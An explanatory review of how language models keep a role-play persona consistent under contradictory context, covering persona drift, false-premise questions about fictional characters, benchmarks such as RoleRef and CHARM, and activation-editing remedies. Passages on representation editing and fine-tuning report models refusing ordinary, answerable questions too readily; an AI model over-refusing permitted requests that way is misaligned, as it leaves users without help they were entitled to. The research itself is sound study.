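# How language models keep a character consistent when the context contradicts it

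## What a persona is and how a context can contradict it

A large language model writes by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text, one at a time. People usually want it to answer as a particular character, such as a wizard in a game, a patient for medical students to interview, Napoleon, or the helpful assistant that the model's maker designed. This character is the model's persona, and it consists of traits, knowledge, values and a way of talking. Whoever sets up the model usually describes the persona in a profile, which may run from five short sentences to several pages. The profile normally goes into the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation and that the model is trained to prioritize.

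Contradictory context is anything in the model's input that conflicts with the persona. For example, a user might insist that a model playing a wizard is a chatbot, or ask a model playing Napoleon how he felt after winning at Waterloo. Persona fidelity is how closely the model's responses match the persona's knowledge, traits, values and style. Persona drift is the gradual loss of those traits as a conversation grows longer.

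### Early history

*Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) traced the inconsistency of chat programs of the time to their training data. A model trained on conversations from many different people learns an average of them, without specific traits such as a job or a favourite band. The paper introduced a dataset called PersonaChat to address this. Paid online workers wrote 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each. Pairs of workers then each took on a random persona and chatted to get to know each other, producing 10,907 dialogues with 162,064 messages. Other workers rewrote the personas so that a model could not score well by matching words. For example, "I like basketball" became a line about being a fan of Michael Jordan. Models that received the persona predicted the next message better than models that did not.

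Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) found in *Am I Me or You?* that dialogue models confused their own identity with their partner's. They trained BlenderBot further on conversations from a fantasy role-playing game and asked people to flag every message in which it mistook who it was. People flagged about 6.5 percent of messages, and about 35 percent of conversations contained at least one flagged message. In one exchange, a model playing a guest met a thief and said that it had come to steal.

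The errors did not fall when Shuster and colleagues lengthened the text the model could read from the last 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,024, enough to keep the whole character description in view. They came to 7.4 percent of messages and 38 percent of conversations, though with a hundred conversations per model the rise may be noise. The researchers then made the model attend to its character description a second time while composing, and had a separate classifier pick the candidate reply that best fitted the character. Together these changes cut the affected conversations to 14.7 percent, against 5 percent for human players. The figures are dated, since they come from a model far smaller than current ones, but the observation that a model can have its full profile in view and still speak as someone else has held up better.

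*The Oscars of AI Theater* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes how persona profiles have grown from sparse descriptions, often little more than a location and a few hobbies, into whole characters with relationships, scenes and a history that changes over time.

### How a model comes to speak as a character

Many researchers now work from the account in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). In pre-training, a model learns to predict how books, articles, code and forum threads continue. To predict well, it needs some representation of the people in the text. In the paper's example, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue that story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them wants and what Linda does not know. At this stage, the model can continue text in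 a great many voices without having one of its own.

In post-training, the developer narrows the range of characters by adjusting the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" until the Assistant's replies are helpful, accurate and harmless. On this account, the Assistant is still a character whose lines the model predicts, much as an author writes a character's lines. It is the default persona, which the model shows when nobody has assigned another. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) relays the argument that the assistant is an underspecified fictional figure and that the model fills the gaps with patterns from across its training data.

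Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. It changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that persist from one conversation to the next, and can affect behavior well beyond what the examples cover. Marks and colleagues cite a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then also stated that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century speaker might.

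Activations are the temporary numbers a model computes while it processes text. Researchers can read and alter them. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activations that control character traits. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations, which changes the model's behaviour without retraining it.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used both techniques to locate the default persona. They had three models play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. The main dimension of variation ran from bards and ghosts to consultants and reviewers, with the default assistant close to the consultants' extreme. Steering away from that extreme made the models more likely to give up their assistant identity, and strong steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Nearly the same dimensions appeared in a version of one model without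 post-training. This fits the idea that post-training selects a character the model can already play, though Lu and colleagues conclude that it ties the model to that character only loosely.

### Four sources, and what happens when they disagree

During a conversation, a model draws on four sources to play a character. The profile describes the character. Parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training, fills in what the profile omits, so a profile of Napoleon doesn't need to explain Waterloo. The conversation so far shows how the character talks and what has happened to it. The model's default persona shapes whatever the other three leave unspecified.

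The boundaries are a little artificial. The weights hold both parametric knowledge, which is what a model can recall about the world, and the default persona, which is how training has disposed it to speak. The profile and the conversation are both text in the input, and they differ mainly in the priority that training gives the system prompt.

In February 2026, an accident separated two sources of a persona, the profile in the system prompt and the conversation history. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, describes a personal agent named Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, that ran around the clock and received scheduled "heartbeat" messages telling it to check for anything that needed doing. One day its user said hello, and the reply referred to Paul as somebody else. The surrounding software had sent the profile when a session began but omitted it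 whenever the session resumed, so the model had the full conversation history but no profile. Fraile Navarro had suspected that repeated heartbeats wore the persona away, but 46 tests with the profile in the system prompt on every turn produced no failures, even in a word-for-word replay of the incident.

Recreating that fault produced failures in 37 of 40 sessions, compared with none in 20 sessions that kept the profile. The conversation could substitute for the profile for a while. When a rich exchange with a human came just before the first turn without the profile, the model kept the Paul persona in all 20 sessions. When a single heartbeat preceded that turn instead, all 10 sessions failed in some way. The model fell back to its default persona, with replies such as "I'm Claude".

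Some agents went back to chatting normally after the user corrected them. When asked whom the user was talking to, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents with the profile in place. Fraile Navarro devised this scoring after coders disagreed about the original scheme, which gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17. The experiments cover one model in one piece of software, so the rates may not apply elsewhere, but they do distinguish a persona that is only present in the context from one the model is speaking as.

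*ANIMASK* (2026) tested six models on longer material by having them replay characters through simulated stories. When the models had an explicit profile, average scores for the character's knowledge, relations and traits were between 87 and 96 out of 100 and typically did not decline. Without a profile, the models had to infer the character from the story world and earlier scenes, and they matched the character less well as the transcript grew.

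A contradiction is a clash between two of the four sources, or between the persona and the question it is asked. *When Roles Fail* (2026) gives a clear example of a profile conflicting with parametric knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash was assigned to criticise political statements, but in two of five runs it endorsed the statement that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, a view with wide support among economists. *EvolvingWorld* (2026), a framework for role-play in literary settings, addresses conflicts between the persona and the question with a rule that an ordinary farmer should show no command of advanced magical theory.

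| What clashes | Example | Source of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Profile and parametric knowledge | A critic of a claim about rent control ends up defending it | *When Roles Fail* |
| Profile and conversation | A guest talking to a thief declares himself the thief | Shuster and colleagues |
| Profile and default persona | An agent set up as Paul says that it is Claude | Fraile Navarro |
| Parametric knowledge and conversation | Harry Potter and Draco Malfoy are friends in the scene so far and rivals in the novels | Invented illustration |
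| Parametric knowledge and default persona | An AI assistant explains sugar cravings by what "our ancestors" ate | Marks and colleagues |
| Conversation and default persona | A user in distress draws the model out of its usual assistant manner | Lu and colleagues |
| Persona and question | A user asks an ordinary farmer to expound magical theory | *EvolvingWorld* |

Questions that clash with the persona come in several varieties, which the RoleRef benchmark sorts by what exactly the question gets wrong.

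The profile should not always take precedence. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions by authority. Hard safety rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Both developers and users can override defaults such as tone. In an example from the first version of the Model Spec, presented in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), a developer casts the model as a maths tutor for a ninth-grade pupil. If the pupil's instructions conflict with the developer's, the developer's prevail. But a user who asks for a roasting should generally get one, even if the default tone is polite. Whether the rent-control critic failed depends on whether the aim was to have a debater or an honest analyst.

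### What should stay fixed, what may move and what needs a limit

People do not behave identically from one hour to the next, and a character that did would be a poor imitation of one. *Agent Sociodrama* (2026) builds the distinction into its notation. Each simulated character has a persona P, made up of identity, traits and behavioural limits, which never changes during an episode. It also has an emotional state S between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is neutral. After each round the state updates by a rule of the form

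S(next) = U(P, S(now), E),

where E stands for the events the character has just witnessed. Because P appears in the rule, one insult can enrage a proud character and hardly touch a placid one. The mood moves, and it moves in a way that belongs to the character.

A persona's identity, core traits and values are consistent if they stay the same throughout. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic similarly asks for a stable core of character and values while tone adapts to the setting. A stable trait can still lead to different actions. *Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026) draws on personality psychology to show that people follow regular if–then patterns, such as being quiet in one kind of company and talkative in another, and that social norms can push people of different temperaments to the same choice. A single action is therefore weak evidence about a trait.

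A character's mood and tactics can change and still be consistent if the changes have a cause. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) scores persona stability and emotional development separately. It lowers the stability score if identity or values shift during a session, and the development score if feelings reverse or vanish without an event to justify the change. A character who stayed cheerful through a funeral could score well on stability and badly on development.

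The place of values in a persona is less settled. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) follows a framework from psychology that puts values in the same layer as goals and strategies, above basic traits and below the life story. *EvolvingWorld* lets core values change if something significant in the plot justifies it. Researchers also disagree about how much a character should change.

A character is consistent in this sense if it uses only knowledge it could have, which is difficult because the model nearly always knows more. *TimeChara* (2024) tests this by placing a character at one point in a story and checking whether it reveals things it cannot yet know. A reply can fail this test even if it sounds exactly like the character. According to *Staying In Character* (2026), most benchmarks check whether a response matches the persona and give less evidence on whether the character should have known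 the fact at all.

### How researchers measure fidelity

Researchers use four main kinds of test. Personality questionnaires, often the ones psychologists give to people, produce trait scores that researchers compare with those expected of the character. Factual questions check what the character remembers and whether it shows knowledge it shouldn't have. These are the easiest to mark, but *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) points out that an agent can recall every fact in its profile and still show none of the character's temperament.

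For open-ended conversation, most projects now use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's responses against a written rubric. Lu and colleagues used one to sort responses into three classes: full role-play, partial role-play in which the model still identified as an AI, and no role-play. In *DynSess* (2026), the judge starts at three points out of five, changes the score only on explicit evidence, and lowers it if the character slides into what the rubric calls a "generic AI tone".

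Researchers still check LLM judges against human raters. Chen and colleagues call human evaluation the most crucial method in industry, perhaps the only reliable one, though it is expensive and requires people who know the character. One team recruited five devoted Harry Potter fans to annotate Harry's behaviour. In the Paul experiments, a human coder and an LLM judge agreed closely on whether the agent had recognised the channel it was using (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and somewhat less closely on whether it had disowned its identity (0.80). The coding failed on replies that mentioned both names, such as one that described Paul as having Opus 4.5 "under the hood".

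## Questions that assume something false about the character

A question can contradict a persona by assuming something false about the character. In an example from *FURINA* (2025), a role-play benchmark, a user tells Harry Potter that it is hard to believe he was in Hufflepuff. A common mistake is to thank the user and claim to have lived by Hufflepuff's values. Harry was in Gryffindor, but his house isn't in the prompt, so the model has to rely on what it learned from the books.

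Other false premises combine different stories. Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, collected scripts for 1,152 stories and used GPT-4 to write 18,000 questions meant to get characters to talk about things outside their own stories. In one, a user asks Anakin Skywalker of *Star Wars* how his friendship with Spock, a *Star Trek* character, influenced his decisions in the Clone Wars. A model with an ordinary role-play prompt described Spock as a mentor and ally. Accuracy was lower for minor characters, about whom a model has learned less.

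### Four kinds of conflict

Liu, An and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me What You Don't Know*, sorted such questions into four types and built a benchmark called RoleRef to test how models respond to them. Their running example is a model playing Gandalf, the wizard in *The Lord of the Rings*.

| Conflict | Question to Gandalf | What is wrong | A good reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role setting | Why did Aunt Petunia dye old clothes grey for Harry Potter? | These people belong to another story | He has no idea what the user is talking about |
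| Role profile | How can I become omnipotent like you? | The profile says that he is not omnipotent | He laughs off the flattery and says so |
| Factual knowledge | How did invisibility spells help you evade the Black Riders? | He used no such spells | He corrects the user |
| Absent knowledge | Were you there when Goldberry said goodbye to Frodo? | He was somewhere else | He says that he was not present |

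A model can detect setting and profile conflicts by comparing the question with its prompt, but to detect factual and absent-knowledge conflicts it must use what it learned about the novel in training. An absent-knowledge question may not contain a false statement. The user may only ask whether Gandalf was at the farewell scene, and a model that learned about the scene in training may place him there. In Liu and colleagues' example of a bad reply, Gandalf says he was present in the shadows.

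RoleRef extends TimeChara, the benchmark that places characters at one point in a story. GPT-4o wrote the new questions and reference replies. For profile conflicts, it split a Wikipedia-based profile into single facts and falsified them, for example by swapping a person or a place. For the two kinds of conflict that depend on memory, it summarised the novels in segments and wrote questions from the summaries. The setting conflicts took less work because Liu and colleagues could reuse ordinary questions for characters from other series. GPT-4o then discarded questions for which it found no evidence in the source.

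About 44,800 questions remained, including 11,838 ordinary ones that a character should answer, 16,455 setting conflicts and only 2,104 absent-knowledge conflicts. In a manual check of 100 examples, 96 questions had supporting evidence in the source and 93 replies fitted the character's knowledge.

GPT-4o also judged the replies, giving each one 0, 1 or 2 points on nine criteria, and the reported score is the average. Two criteria measure whether the reply notices the error and whether it refuses to answer. The others cover the character's background, style, personality and abilities, and the reply's relevance, usefulness and accuracy. A reply that accepted a false premise and got zeros for noticing, refusing and accuracy would therefore still average 1.33 if it earned full marks on the other six criteria.

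The prompt told models to refuse questions that went beyond their knowledge or contradicted the profile. It also told them they must know everything about the character, which may have led them to make up some answers.

GPT-4o had the best overall results. It scored 1.98 on ordinary questions, 1.99 on setting conflicts and 1.81 on profile conflicts, but only 1.49 on factual conflicts and 1.38 on absent knowledge. Every other model also scored lower on those last two types. Larger models usually did better, but GPT-3.5 Turbo matched GPT-4o on absent knowledge, and Mistral-7B scored 1.26 there, against 0.92 for the larger Mixtral-8x7B.

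These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities. The difficulty with memory also appears outside RoleRef. In *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2024) gave 21 models 990 questions for nine famous characters. Half the questions contained a mistake that the character could correct, and half mentioned something that the character could never have heard of. Llama-3-70B properly handled 65 percent of the questions about unfamiliar things, but it caught only 33 percent of the mistakes about things the character knew. GPT-4o handled 52 percent of the former and caught 44 percent of the latter.

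In one of these questions, a user asks Llama-3-8B, playing Beethoven, whether he remembers Karl Amenda, the friend who taught him violin and viola. The model replied with warm memories of Amenda's lessons, although Beethoven's teacher was a relative, Franz Rovantini. Models seem to find plausible mistakes like this harder to catch. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model playing Gandalf scoffed at the idea that he had helped the Black Riders across a river, but agreed that he had recommended an inn to Frodo, although Tom Bombadil had recommended it.

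### Evidence from inside the models

A model that accepts a false premise may have detected the conflict and answered anyway, or it may have processed the question like any other. To find out which, Liu and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. If a probe can separate questions that conflict with the character from ordinary ones, the activations contain information about the conflict.

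The probes were more accurate on setting and profile conflicts than on the two conflicts that depend on memory. Liu and colleagues trained them on 200 questions from each of three groups (ordinary questions, setting conflicts and factual conflicts) and tested them on all five. Some of the weakness on memory conflicts could come from having no absent-knowledge questions in the training set. But the training set had no profile conflicts either, and the probes were more accurate on those.

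Liu and colleagues also used t-SNE, which maps points from thousands of dimensions onto two while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. On the map of Llama-3.1-8B's last layer, each character formed a cluster, and characters from the same series were close to one another. Setting and profile conflicts occupied a separate area, which they call the rejection region. Most factual and absent-knowledge conflicts lay among the ordinary questions, in what they call the direct response region.

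Zhang and colleagues found a similar overlap in Llama-3-8B between correct questions and questions with a mistake about the character's life. *Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studied questions about events after the character's death. Models often failed to abstain, and probes showed that the models' activations did not reliably encode that the character was dead.

The findings suggest that the models represent a plausible false premise much as they represent a true one, which would explain why they answer questions that contain it. But the findings don't prove that the models lack information that distinguishes the two. A two-dimensional map can hide a separation that exists in the full space, and a better probe might detect one.

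### Deriving a rejection direction

Liu and colleagues then tried to steer conflicting questions towards the rejection region. Their method, which they call representation editing, requires no training. For each character, they take N conflicting questions and N ordinary ones and record the activations at every layer. For pair i at a given layer, the difference is

Δh(i) = h_conflict(i) − h_ordinary(i).

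The average over all pairs is the rejection direction:

d = (1/N) × [Δh(1) + Δh(2) + … + Δh(N)].

An average of differences equals the difference between the averages, so d points from the centre of the ordinary questions to the centre of the conflicting ones. Anything both groups share, such as being addressed to Gandalf, cancels out.

Some of what remains is noise. A dimension may have a positive average because it rises a little in every pair, or because it rises sharply in one pair and falls in the next. Only the steady rise is a dependable sign of conflict. The method therefore calculates each dimension's variance across the pairs and sets d to zero in dimensions where the variance exceeds a threshold τ, which gives the cleaned direction d′.

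When a new question produces the activations h, the method compares them with d′ by cosine similarity:

sim(h, d′) = (h · d′) / (‖h‖ × ‖d′‖).

The result is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the result exceeds a second threshold, θ, the method replaces h with h + λd′, where λ sets the strength of the change. Otherwise it leaves h unchanged.

The second threshold protects ordinary questions. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) explains that steering every input can disturb behaviour that needs no correction. For instance, strengthening a model's refusal of harmful requests can also suppress good answers to harmless ones.

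For a small worked example, take an invented model with three dimensions instead of several thousand, and two pairs of questions:

| | Conflicting | Ordinary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (3, 2, 5) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 4) |
| Pair 2 | (4, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 2) | (2, 1, −2) |
| Average | | | (2, 1, 1) |

The first two dimensions of the difference are the same in both pairs, so their variance is 0. The third has a variance of 9. With τ = 1, the third dimension drops out, and d′ = (2, 1, 0).

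Suppose a new question has activations (2, 2, 1). Their dot product with d′ is 6, and the two lengths are 3 and about 2.24, so the similarity is 6 / 6.71, or 0.89. This is above θ = 0.5, so the method edits the activations. With λ = 0.5, it adds (1, 0.5, 0), which gives (3, 2.5, 1). A question with activations (2, −2, 1) has a similarity of only 0.30, so the method leaves them unchanged.

Leaving that last question alone is right if it is an ordinary one. But if it contains a false premise and the model represents it like an ordinary question, the method does nothing, even though correction is most needed here. The method strengthens signs of conflict already in the activations, so it should work best on setting and profile conflicts.

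### Editing compared with training

Liu and colleagues compared editing with two forms of boundary-aware training, full fine-tuning and LoRA, both using RoleRef. Full fine-tuning changed all 7 to 8 billion of a model's weights, while LoRA froze those weights and trained about 5 to 7 million additional ones. The table shows the scores GPT-4o gave, averaged over four models.

| Method | Ordinary | Role setting | Role profile | Factual knowledge | Absent knowledge |
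|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.51 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.75 | 1.97 | 1.62 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| LoRA | 1.72 | 1.95 | 1.58 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| Editing | 1.86 | 1.94 | 1.66 | 1.15 | 1.07 |

Editing barely affected ordinary answers, while both kinds of training made them worse, presumably because the models learned to refuse too readily. LoRA did best on the conflicts that depend on memory. With Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the absent-knowledge score from 0.88 to 1.38, the same as GPT-4o's, while editing raised it only to 1.01. Editing's improvement on setting conflicts came almost entirely from Qwen2-7B, whose score rose from 1.39 to 1.91. The other three models were already close to the maximum.

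Editing had the highest overall average, 1.54, but led LoRA by only 0.02. The judge was also the model that had written the questions. Liu and colleagues repeated the scoring for Llama-3-8B with three other LLM judges. Editing averaged 1.54 across those judges, and both kinds of training averaged 1.55.

Five novel enthusiasts also rated replies from Llama-3-8B on the same nine criteria. Editing raised their scores from 1.62 to 1.78 on profile conflicts and from 1.16 to 1.19 on factual conflicts. Their score for absent knowledge stayed at 1.02, whereas GPT-4o's score for the same model rose from 0.75 to 0.89. The human ratings are closer to what the method's design suggests. The raters also gave the model 1.14 on absent knowledge after either kind of training, so they could detect an improvement there when training produced one.

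Editing did less harm to general conversation than fine-tuning, at least in some models. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks scored out of ten, the edited Mistral-7B scored 7.69, compared with 6.91 with LoRA and 6.09 with full fine-tuning. For Llama-3-8B, editing and LoRA were level. Liu and colleagues did not test editing on models with more than 8 billion parameters.

*Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) applies the same subtraction to average activations for questions that a model can and cannot answer, and uses the result to train the model to abstain when it lacks knowledge. A role-playing model often also has to decline questions that it could answer.

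### Recognising a boundary and answering past it

*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that recognise the limits of a character's knowledge also respect them. Its benchmark has 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. Some questions present historical characters with modern concepts, such as smartphones. Others concern people from outside the character's world.

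An awareness question is a yes-or-no question about whether a character knows a subject, for example whether Shakespeare knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*. A compliance question is a multiple-choice question about a fact of her life, and one of its five options is that Shakespeare cannot answer. Han and colleagues call it a compliance gap when a model denies knowing about the subject but then does not choose that option.

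A model can fall into this gap by guessing. To identify cases in which it used knowledge that it should have held back, which Han and colleagues call parametric override, they applied a three-step check:

1. Playing Shakespeare, the model says that it does not know Beth Harmon.
2. Still playing Shakespeare, but in a separate run, it correctly answers that Mr Shaibel, the custodian at her orphanage, taught her chess.
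3. Playing Beth Harmon, it gives the same correct answer when asked who taught her.

The override rate is the share of cases that pass the third step, counting only cases that passed the first two. Han and colleagues calculated it only for questions about people from outside the character's world. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Awareness correct | Abstained when it should | Gap, modern concepts | Gap, outside people | Override rate |
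|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 18.9 | 65.0 | 78.0 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 45.2 | 4.5 | 87.8 | 98.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0 | 64.4 | 6.8 | 55.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 37.5 | 41.0 | 60.9 | 87.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.8 | 41.1 | 18.0 | 53.3 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 59.5 | 18.2 | 30.1 | 50.5 |

The newer commercial models have nearly stopped letting historical characters discuss smartphones. With people from outside the character's world, GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-4o.

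The override rates don't measure how often a model fails. GPT-4o's 78.3 percent is based on only 60 cases. It recognised the boundary on 588 questions about outside people but picked the correct fact on only those 60. It rarely abstained, so most of its failures were wrong answers. Override explains much more of GPT-5.5's behaviour, because that model picked the correct fact on 519 of 643 such questions and passed the third step on 510 of them.

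The wording of the test may also inflate the gap. The compliance prompt tells the model to select the correct answer and, in the next sentence, to choose what the character would most likely say. Those instructions conflict for a question about Beth Harmon's teacher. When Han and colleagues put the awareness question first in the same conversation, GPT-4o's abstention rate on questions about outside people rose from 10.4 to 80.6 percent. They caution that the model may only have been staying consistent with its previous answer. It is still easy to try asking a model what its character knows before asking for the reply.

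GPT-4o's near-perfect score of 1.99 on RoleRef's setting conflicts, which also concern people from other stories, evidently does not carry over to CHARM's format. RoleRef gave the model a detailed profile, an explicit instruction to refuse and the freedom to reply in its own words, while CHARM gave it a one-line profile and a multiple-choice quiz.

### When the prompt itself gives too much away

In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) ran a stricter test of whether models can respect a boundary stated in the prompt. In one scene, a game character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion then asks what they said. The model playing the character can read the Spanish, but the prompt lists the languages the character knows.

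Each of the 480 scenes has a twin with a different object and place. Zhang's score is the share of replies that name the scene's hidden fact minus the share that name the twin's, which removes lucky guesses. A score of 100 points would mean the character always revealed the hidden fact.

The 11 open-weight models averaged 67 points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72 for speech it could not hear. When Zhang asked separately what the character could perceive, most of them answered correctly. In one reply, a character reported that the speakers were discussing an envelope, said it couldn't understand a word, and then mentioned a parking lot.

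The best commercial models have largely solved this version of the problem. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never scored above 1 point in the main tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 never scored above 5.4. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26 when the prompt only listed the character's languages, but its score fell to 3 with more reasoning effort.

Small changes in the prompt could undo good behaviour in other models. Gemma-4-31B rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data, and Qwen3.8-27B rose from 9 to 68 with a different character description. Among the commercial models, combining such changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four stayed at or below 1 point. RoleRef's finding that models handle conflicts with the prompt well therefore holds only for some models and formats.

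Zhang suggests fiction may be partly responsible, since novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things the characters miss. Consistent with this, open-weight models revealed nearly as much when they wrote the character's line in the role of the scene's author as when they played the character.

### Controlling what the model draws on

The most reliable remedy in Zhang's experiments was to keep hidden information out of the input. Software replaced each event the character could not perceive with whatever the character could still observe, such as somebody putting something away. The average leak across open-weight models fell from 61 points to zero, and characters still reported what they were allowed to know just as readily. When the models filtered the input themselves, they often removed permitted information too.

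This works when the secret is in the prompt, but no filter on the input can remove what a model learned in training. Supplying passages from the story does not solve the problem either. *Staying In Character* tested this on 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels, including questions the character could answer and questions it should decline. Without extra material, characters answered 36 percent of the answerable questions correctly and declined 38 percent of those they should have declined. Ordinary retrieval, which looks up relevant passages, raised correct answers to 64 percent but cut correct refusals to 10 percent.

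The paper's system, ReverieMem, gives each character first-person summaries of the scenes it attended and labels every other fact with the characters who could know it. Inspector Lestrade, for example, should not confirm a deduction that Sherlock Holmes made while Lestrade was elsewhere. ReverieMem got 68 percent of the answerable questions right and correctly declined 81 percent of the rest. Without the restriction on who could know what, the figures were 55 and 50 percent. Making the labels takes work, since the researchers checked each fact and its label against the novel.

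RoleFact, a method from Sadeq and colleagues, lets a model use its memory of a story only when its confidence seems high. The model drafts a reply, splits it into single claims and checks each one against passages from the script. If the passages don't support a claim, the model judges several times whether the story does. RoleFact keeps the claim if at least 60 percent of those judgements are positive. The model then rewrites the reply without the claims that fail.

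On the questions that mixed up different stories, RoleFact raised the share of GPT-3.5's claims supported by the script from 0.61 to 0.72. A stricter version that allowed only claims supported by the retrieved passages reached 0.65, and its replies contained fewer supported facts. When Sadeq and colleagues disguised the names in the prompt so that the model could not easily use its memory, RoleFact's score dropped to 0.56. The model's own knowledge can cause a character's mistakes, but it also enables the character to correct a user.

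Zhang and colleagues instead used retrieval to help a character catch false premises. Before considering the question, the model recalls related memories. It then looks them up in the character's Wikipedia material and writes out its doubts about what the user said. GPT-3.5's success rate rose from 25 to 80 percent across both kinds of error. When a question assumed that Amenda had taught Beethoven, Llama-3-8B playing Beethoven with simple retrieval named another wrong teacher, Ignaz Schuppanzigh. With the full method, it doubted that Amenda had taught him and named Rovantini.

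## One character in several versions and at several moments

A model must identify which facts belong to its character before it can correct a false premise, and one name can cover several sets of facts. "Spider-Man" may mean the Peter Parker of the comics, who built his web-shooting devices, the Peter Parker of the 2002 film, whose body produces the webs, or Miles Morales, a different person. Each belongs to its own continuity, a set of stories that share one history. The facts also depend on the moment in the story, since a character in a novel knows less in chapter 3 than in chapter 30.

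A model learns about all these versions and moments in training, often from articles and fan discussions that cover the whole story at once. This parametric knowledge isn't sorted by continuity or chapter, so a reply can be true of the character in another version or at another moment but contradict the persona in the profile.

### Ninety versions of thirty heroes

*Beyond One World* (Ngokpol, Kerdthaisong et al., 2025) tests whether models can keep different versions of the same character apart. It covers 90 versions of 30 superheroes from Marvel and DC comics, films and animated series. Each version has about 15 multiple-choice questions on life events, for a total of 1,346: three on childhood, three on the time before the character became a hero, and nine on life as a hero. Human experts wrote the questions and the right answers, and GPT-4o-mini generated the wrong ones. Another 1,080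 questions present moral dilemmas with two options, such as saving one person or serving the greater good. An answer to a dilemma counts as correct if it matches the choice that the benchmark assigns to the hero.

In the cross-version test, a model plays one version of a hero and answers questions written for a different version. Guessing would score about 0.25 on life events and 0.50 on dilemmas.

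| Model | Events | Events, step-by-step reasoning | Events, cross-version | Dilemmas | Dilemmas, cross-version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.626 | 0.646 | 0.585 | 0.696 | 0.634 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.638 | 0.637 | 0.451 | 0.596 | 0.553 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 0.663 | 0.388 | 0.423 | 0.474 | 0.439 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.652 | 0.546 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.615 | 0.502 | 0.592 | 0.563 | 0.558 |
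| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.704 | 0.651 | 0.650 | 0.660 | 0.689 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.637 | 0.620 | 0.591 | 0.571 | 0.600 |

Ngokpol and colleagues conclude that generalising across versions of a character remains a major obstacle. Their results support this mainly for the two Gemini models, which lost 24 and 19 points on life events, while the other five models lost 2 to 5 points. On dilemmas, the average drop was 2.5 points, and both Claude models did slightly better in the cross-version test.

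The effect of step-by-step reasoning is also unclear. GPT-4o-mini gained 0.02 on life events when the prompt asked it to reason first, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking fell from 0.663 to 0.388. Ngokpol and colleagues suggest that this reasoning can make stronger models less accurate. But they also capped every answer at 1,024 tokens, and a model that reasons at length may reach the cap before it picks an option. Even without the instruction to reason, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking scored below chance on the dilemmas, as would happen if some of its replies contained no choice. Cut-off replies may also explain part of its cross-version drop.

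### Matching reasons to actions

*Beyond One World* also measures whether a hero's reasons fit the hero's decision. Its think-act matching score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two spans of a reply, the inner deliberation and the outward action. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning.

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest accuracy on dilemmas and the lowest match, 0.292. GPT-4o-mini had the highest match, 0.526. An LLM judge that rated thinking and acting separately, from 0 to 5, gave DeepSeek-R1 2.4 for thinking and 3.4 for acting. (The judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave its own replies the highest ratings on dilemmas.)

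Ngokpol and colleagues propose the match as a proxy for a model's trustworthiness. That claim seems too strong, because embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. "I must not kill him" and "I kill him" share a topic and nearly all their words, so they would probably match well. A hero who broods about his dead parents for a page and then calls the police might score poorly, even if the brooding explains the call.

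### What a correct cross-version answer would be

The prompt in *Beyond One World* gives only the hero's name and the title of the source work, so the model has to infer from the title which history applies. A wrong answer may mean that the model mixed up two versions or that it never learned the fact. Han and colleagues distinguished these causes in CHARM by asking the same question again while the model played the character who would know the answer, but *Beyond One World* doesn't include this check.

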